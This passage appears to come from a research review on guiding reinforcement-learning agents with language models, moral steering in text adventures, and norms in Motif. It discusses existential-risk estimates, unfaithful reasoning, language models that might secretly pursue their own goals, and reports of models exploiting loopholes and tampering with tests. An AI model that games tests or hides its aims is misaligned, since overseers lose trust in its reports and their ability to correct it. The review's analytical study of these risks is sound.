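| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

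The multiplication is correct, but the reductions are assumptions. The large version divides the first and third probabilities by ten and halves the second, with no experiment to support those factors. The two versions in the table differ by a factor of almost 40, so the conclusion depends heavily on the reductions chosen.

### How much of the argument applies to guided RL agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with RL agents and want research money to go to language agents, so they are not defending systems like Motif. They concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation, and suggest adding modules that use RL for narrow jobs. SayCan and MaestroMotif have roughly that design, with a language model choosing among trained skills.

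In such hybrids, only some parts are readable. People can read ELLM's list of goals, Eureka's reward code and the program that selects MaestroMotif's skills. With Motif, they can read the prompt and the language model's analysis of each pair of messages, but not the reward or the policy, which are both neural networks. Readable parts can also be misleading. For example, Eureka's penalty for fast spinning shrank at higher speeds.

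A language model encodes the fact that a key is only a means of opening something, such as a chest. Motif loses this kind of information when it converts the model's judgements into a number for each message, because the number doesn't record why the event was good. Rewarding an agent for opening doors is useful early in training because doors lead somewhere, but it also gives the agent a reason to open doors for its own sake. SENSEI's agents, which stood beside a locked chest with the key in hand, had much the same problem as the agent that hoarded keys. Potential-based rewards avoid this problem because they cancel out over an episode.

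### Objections and replies

One objection is that the reasons an agent writes down may not be its real ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave plausible arguments for answers that a hint in the prompt had suggested, without mentioning the hint. They reply that a language agent's prompts would contain no such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply seems weak for an agent that reads advice, web pages or its own old notes, any of which could contain a hint.

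Relying only on readable notes can also lower an agent's performance. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had only its own notes than when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Developers who want the higher score therefore have a reason to accept an agent that is harder to follow.

A second worry is that an advanced language model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model doesn't know its outputs steer an agent, that its weights don't change while the agent runs, and that anything it stored for later would be in a memory people can read. This answer is less convincing than it was in 2023 because developers now train language models with RL to work as agents. A model has therefore had practice in that role, and a prompt full of earlier attempts and their results makes the situation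 easy to guess.

They also propose safeguards, such as having a trusted older model grade every plan for danger, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of its language model recommend the same plan. The second measure would catch random errors, but the copies would share many mistakes because they have the same training.

An agent can also understand what it is told to do and still not do it. The models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* exploited some loopholes even after being told to obey the rules.

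Human text may also contain nothing useful for a truly new situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent mining the seabed in a submersible, out of contact with its owners. It meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might carry on mining, but argue that a human might too, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons. That account would be more useful for investigating the harm afterwards than for protecting the creatures.

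#### Easier control for everyone

Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that language agents that obey people will also obey malicious people, so making AI easier to align could make the world less safe. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a trade-off but not that the world would be less safe as a result.

Yum lists good results of aligned language-model systems, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and surveillance, and argues that the bad outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini replies that most of these results depend on better image recognition and better language models, and would happen with or without progress on alignment. The comparison should therefore count only the difference that alignment makes to each result.

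Yum's list also leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. Yum regards the results of misalignment as often fairly harmless, with examples such as translation software that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who worry about misalignment are concerned with agents that competently pursue unintended goals. Yum's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the list, but it could still be true, since neither side estimates how large the two risks are.

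### Knowledge, habits and values

The hope that agents will inherit human-like knowledge conflates several things. Suppose an agent in a text adventure stands outside a house. With knowledge of the world, it can work out that the windows open and that any jewels inside are valuable. If it also knows what people usually do in such games, it can predict that players will climb in and take whatever they can carry. It would still need moral judgement to recognize this as burglary.

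An agent can inherit one kind of human-like knowledge without the others. DECKARD took Minecraft recipes, which have no moral content, from a language model. The conventions that Hu and Sadigh's agents followed in Hanabi are expectations about partners, and they have no moral content either. InstructGPT had enough knowledge of the world and of people to explain how to steal without getting caught, an example Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from earlier work. A good score on a common-sense task is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned the norms people attach to the same objects.

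Knowledge of what people usually do can lead an agent to act against human values, because people in stories and games do many things that the writers and players would condemn in real life. Researchers can measure this in text adventures, where the agent's actions are already in words.

### Moral judgement in text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 adventure games by the 1980s publisher Infocom into a test of moral behaviour. A group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. They recorded whether each event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

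The games' own scores are a poor guide to moral behavior. One game awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another awards none for helping an old man. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by their labels.

Their starting point was CALM, an existing agent in which a small language model proposes commands and Q-learning chooses among them. They added a second language model, trained on a dataset from earlier work by some of the same researchers to predict whether people would call an everyday action wrong. It reads the command as a sentence, such as "I take the jewels." If its immorality score for action a exceeds a threshold, the agent treats the action's value as

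Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10

and otherwise leaves it alone. If taking the jewels has a value of 6 and leaving the house has a value of 4, the deduction turns 6 into −4 and the agent leaves. Like the prior in instructRL, this changes which action the agent picks without counting as reward. A deduction of 10 is so large that it works as a ban.

The immorality figure in the table is the total seriousness of the harm an agent did to others in a game. The last column gives the share of the remaining points the agent earned.

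| Agent | Immorality | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, without moral steering | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward reduced by 0.5 for each action judged immoral | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Value reduced by 10 for each action judged immoral | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The same, with the students' labels instead of a model | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

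The ban lowered immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points, and it worked in 22 of the 25 games. This result concerns the behaviour of trained RL agents, not just a model's answers. The agents also behaved better at every stage of training. A penalty in the reward can't achieve that as easily, because the agent has to steal before it can learn that theft is penalized. A small penalty may also fail to deter the agent, since a theft worth 5 points would still earn 4.5 after a 0.5-point penalty.

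However, the agents earned less than 4% of the points, so they hardly tested how much good behaviour lowers the score. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions and still reach a total of 14.12, which suggests that a full score requires a good deal of wrongdoing. An agent that could finish these games would have to give up points to behave well.

#### Limits of the moral model

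The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 comes from the quality of the judgements. On a hard test of everyday moral questions, the model was right only 63.4% of the time. It also judged commands without their context, so it couldn't tell whose door was meant in "I open the door" or whether "I push the button" was harmless or deadly. A penalty in the reward has an advantage here because it can be applied after the consequences are known, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

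Using the model's score directly, without a threshold, raised immorality to 2.42 and lowered the share of points to 3.08%, apparently because small errors in the score disturbed every choice. A different model, which estimated how pleasant a situation would be, did worse overall, with immorality at 2.44, but was better at preventing the most serious acts, reducing the total for those from 0.054 to 0.040.

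### Filtering what the agent learns from players

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, moved the moral judgement to an earlier stage. Their agent, GALAD, has a network that proposes commands after training on recorded games. Before that training, a large moral model called Delphi estimates how likely people are to call each recorded action bad in its context. Delphi had learned from 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. If L is the usual loss for an example, GALAD trains on

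λ × (1 − P(bad)) × L

where λ is a constant. An action that Delphi considers 90% likely to be bad therefore counts a tenth as much as a harmless one. The network learns to propose it less often, and Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters, needn't run during play.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored the severity labels and included harm to the player, so their figures cannot be compared with those above. "Ban" refers to the 2021 method.

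| Agent | Harm | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Ban | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| Ban, with extra recorded games | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a penalty in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with the moral weights reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD with a ban based on the students' labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

The third row is the clearest sign that skill and values are learned separately. The extra recordings came from programs that play the games perfectly. Learning from them made the agent slightly better at earning points, but harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16 even though the ban was still in force. The agent had learned more about what successful players do, which in these games includes breaking into houses.

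GALAD learned from the same recordings and did the least harm of any agent without access to the students' labels. Its harm score was 15% lower than the ban's. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25% reduction in harm per point of progress, from 0.44 to 0.33. GALAD also used a much larger moral model than the ban did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of filtering the training data.

When the moral weights were reversed, so that the network favoured actions Delphi rated as bad, the agent did more harm and earned fewer points than GALAD. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that these games sometimes require kindness, though this result, too, covers only the first few per cent of each game. Of the forms of guidance, a penalty in the reward lowered the score most, by about a third. An agent trained this way has to learn both aims from a single signal, and an error in the moral part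 disturbs its learning of the task.

Both studies also leave open whether a language model trained only on general text would provide the moral guidance these agents received without being asked for it. The models that steered the agents had been trained on large collections of explicit moral judgements, which people had made for that purpose. The experiments show that RL agents can use such judgements.

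### A norm that depends on the prompt

Motif does rely on a general language model, Llama 2, which seems to have supplied a norm nobody had asked for. Agents that learned from Llama 2's judgements killed their pets much less often than agents that learned from the score. The norm may come as much from Llama 2's later training on human preferences, which is usual for chat models, as from the text it was first trained on.

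It no longer held once the instructions changed. The combat prompt that raised kills by 150% also instructed the language model never to prefer agents that collect gold or go down the dungeon, but it did not mention pets.

The question "Really attack the little dog?" rose in the reward model's ranking along with messages about fighting monsters. Klissarov and colleagues note that the reward had begun to encourage attacks on the pet, and explain that the prompt called for combat regardless of the target.

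Trained agents made more kills, but the change involving pets appeared only in the reward. The study doesn't report how many of the combat agent's pets died. NetHack displays a confirmation question before an attack on a pet, so an agent would earn the reward for seeing the question even if it then answered no. An agent that favors combat and is rewarded for seeing that question would probably attack its dog more often, but nobody measured this.

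Killing monsters is part of NetHack and does no harm, but the way the norm disappeared is worrying. The user asked for something ordinary, and the request also removed a restraint that the user hadn't mentioned and probably hadn't noticed, whereas a person told to fight more would still spare the dog. Because Motif derives the whole reward from one prompt, it has no separate place for norms that should hold whatever the goal. This is also a small, innocent version of Yum's concern, since Motif is convenient because it is easy to steer, and that also made it easy to steer away from a norm.

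#### Keeping norms apart from goals

The simplest remedy would be to add a sentence to the prompt. The combat prompt already includes an instruction never to prefer agents that collect gold, and a similar instruction could cover hurting pets. Klissarov and colleagues did not test this. Adding the instruction would also give up part of the original hope, because the designer would have to think of the pet first. Even then, attacking the pet would bring the agent no penalty, because Motif discards low rewards.

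A ban like the one in the text adventures would still apply if the agent's goal changed, because it restricts the agent's choices and leaves the reward alone. It is harder to apply to keystrokes. A moral model can judge the sentence "Kill the dog", but in NetHack the same act may be a single step to the left. The system would have to predict that the dog is standing there and describe the result in words before the agent moves. Robot motor commands pose the same difficulty. The skills in systems like SayCan come with descriptions, so a moral check fits more naturally there, though it would miss harm done during an acceptable skill, such as knocking over a glass on the way to the sponge.

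Demonstrations can also convey norms without listing them. In *Right in the Right Way*, rewarding language models for answers that resembled demonstrations kept them from tampering with their tests. That method requires examples of the desired behaviour in the task itself, and a general language model was supposed to make such examples unnecessary.

### Whose norms the agent learns

All of these methods treat human judgment as uniform. Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked this assumption for the adventure games by showing paid raters 210 of the marked scenes, along with the 15 turns before each, with five raters per scene. The raters considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the students on whether the action was good or bad in 67% of cases. Agreement fell to 50% when they also had to match on whom the action affected, and to 24% when they had to match on its seriousness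 too.

Context explains some of this disagreement. The students labelled actions by type, so breaking into a house was always bad, while the raters saw why the player had done it. But the raters also disagreed with one another. Pairs of raters agreed on good or bad 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.30. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 76% of cases, probably because most of the marked actions were bad.

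An agent whose harm score falls from 1.48 to 1.26 has moved closer to the students' labels, but about a third of those labels might change with different judges. The large differences between agents would probably remain, though small ones might not.

The judgements also reflect particular cultures. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the labels all lean heavily towards Western norms, and warn against treating them as universal. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to be inclusive by marking a scene if it would be significant under any of five traditions: law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, everyday morality and utilitarianism. The thinkers they cite for these range widely, from Aristotle and Justinian to Kant and Sidgwick, but all are Western. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

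Neither study tested whether this lean changed what the agents did, so it is known to exist in the data but has not yet been shown to cause harm in an RL agent. The steering method would affect how much it matters. A ban removes an action that one culture condemns and another accepts, however useful the action is, and the agent cannot regain it through experience. GALAD's filter only makes such an action rarer, and the reward can still favour it when the network proposes it.

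The students' marks offer a partial remedy because they identify the morally significant scenes, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that others use them as a starting point for labels based on different norms. Researchers could have people in several countries judge the same scenes, train one agent on each set of judgements, and compare the agents' choices. Where the agents made the same choices, designers would have better grounds for calling the inherited norm common sense.
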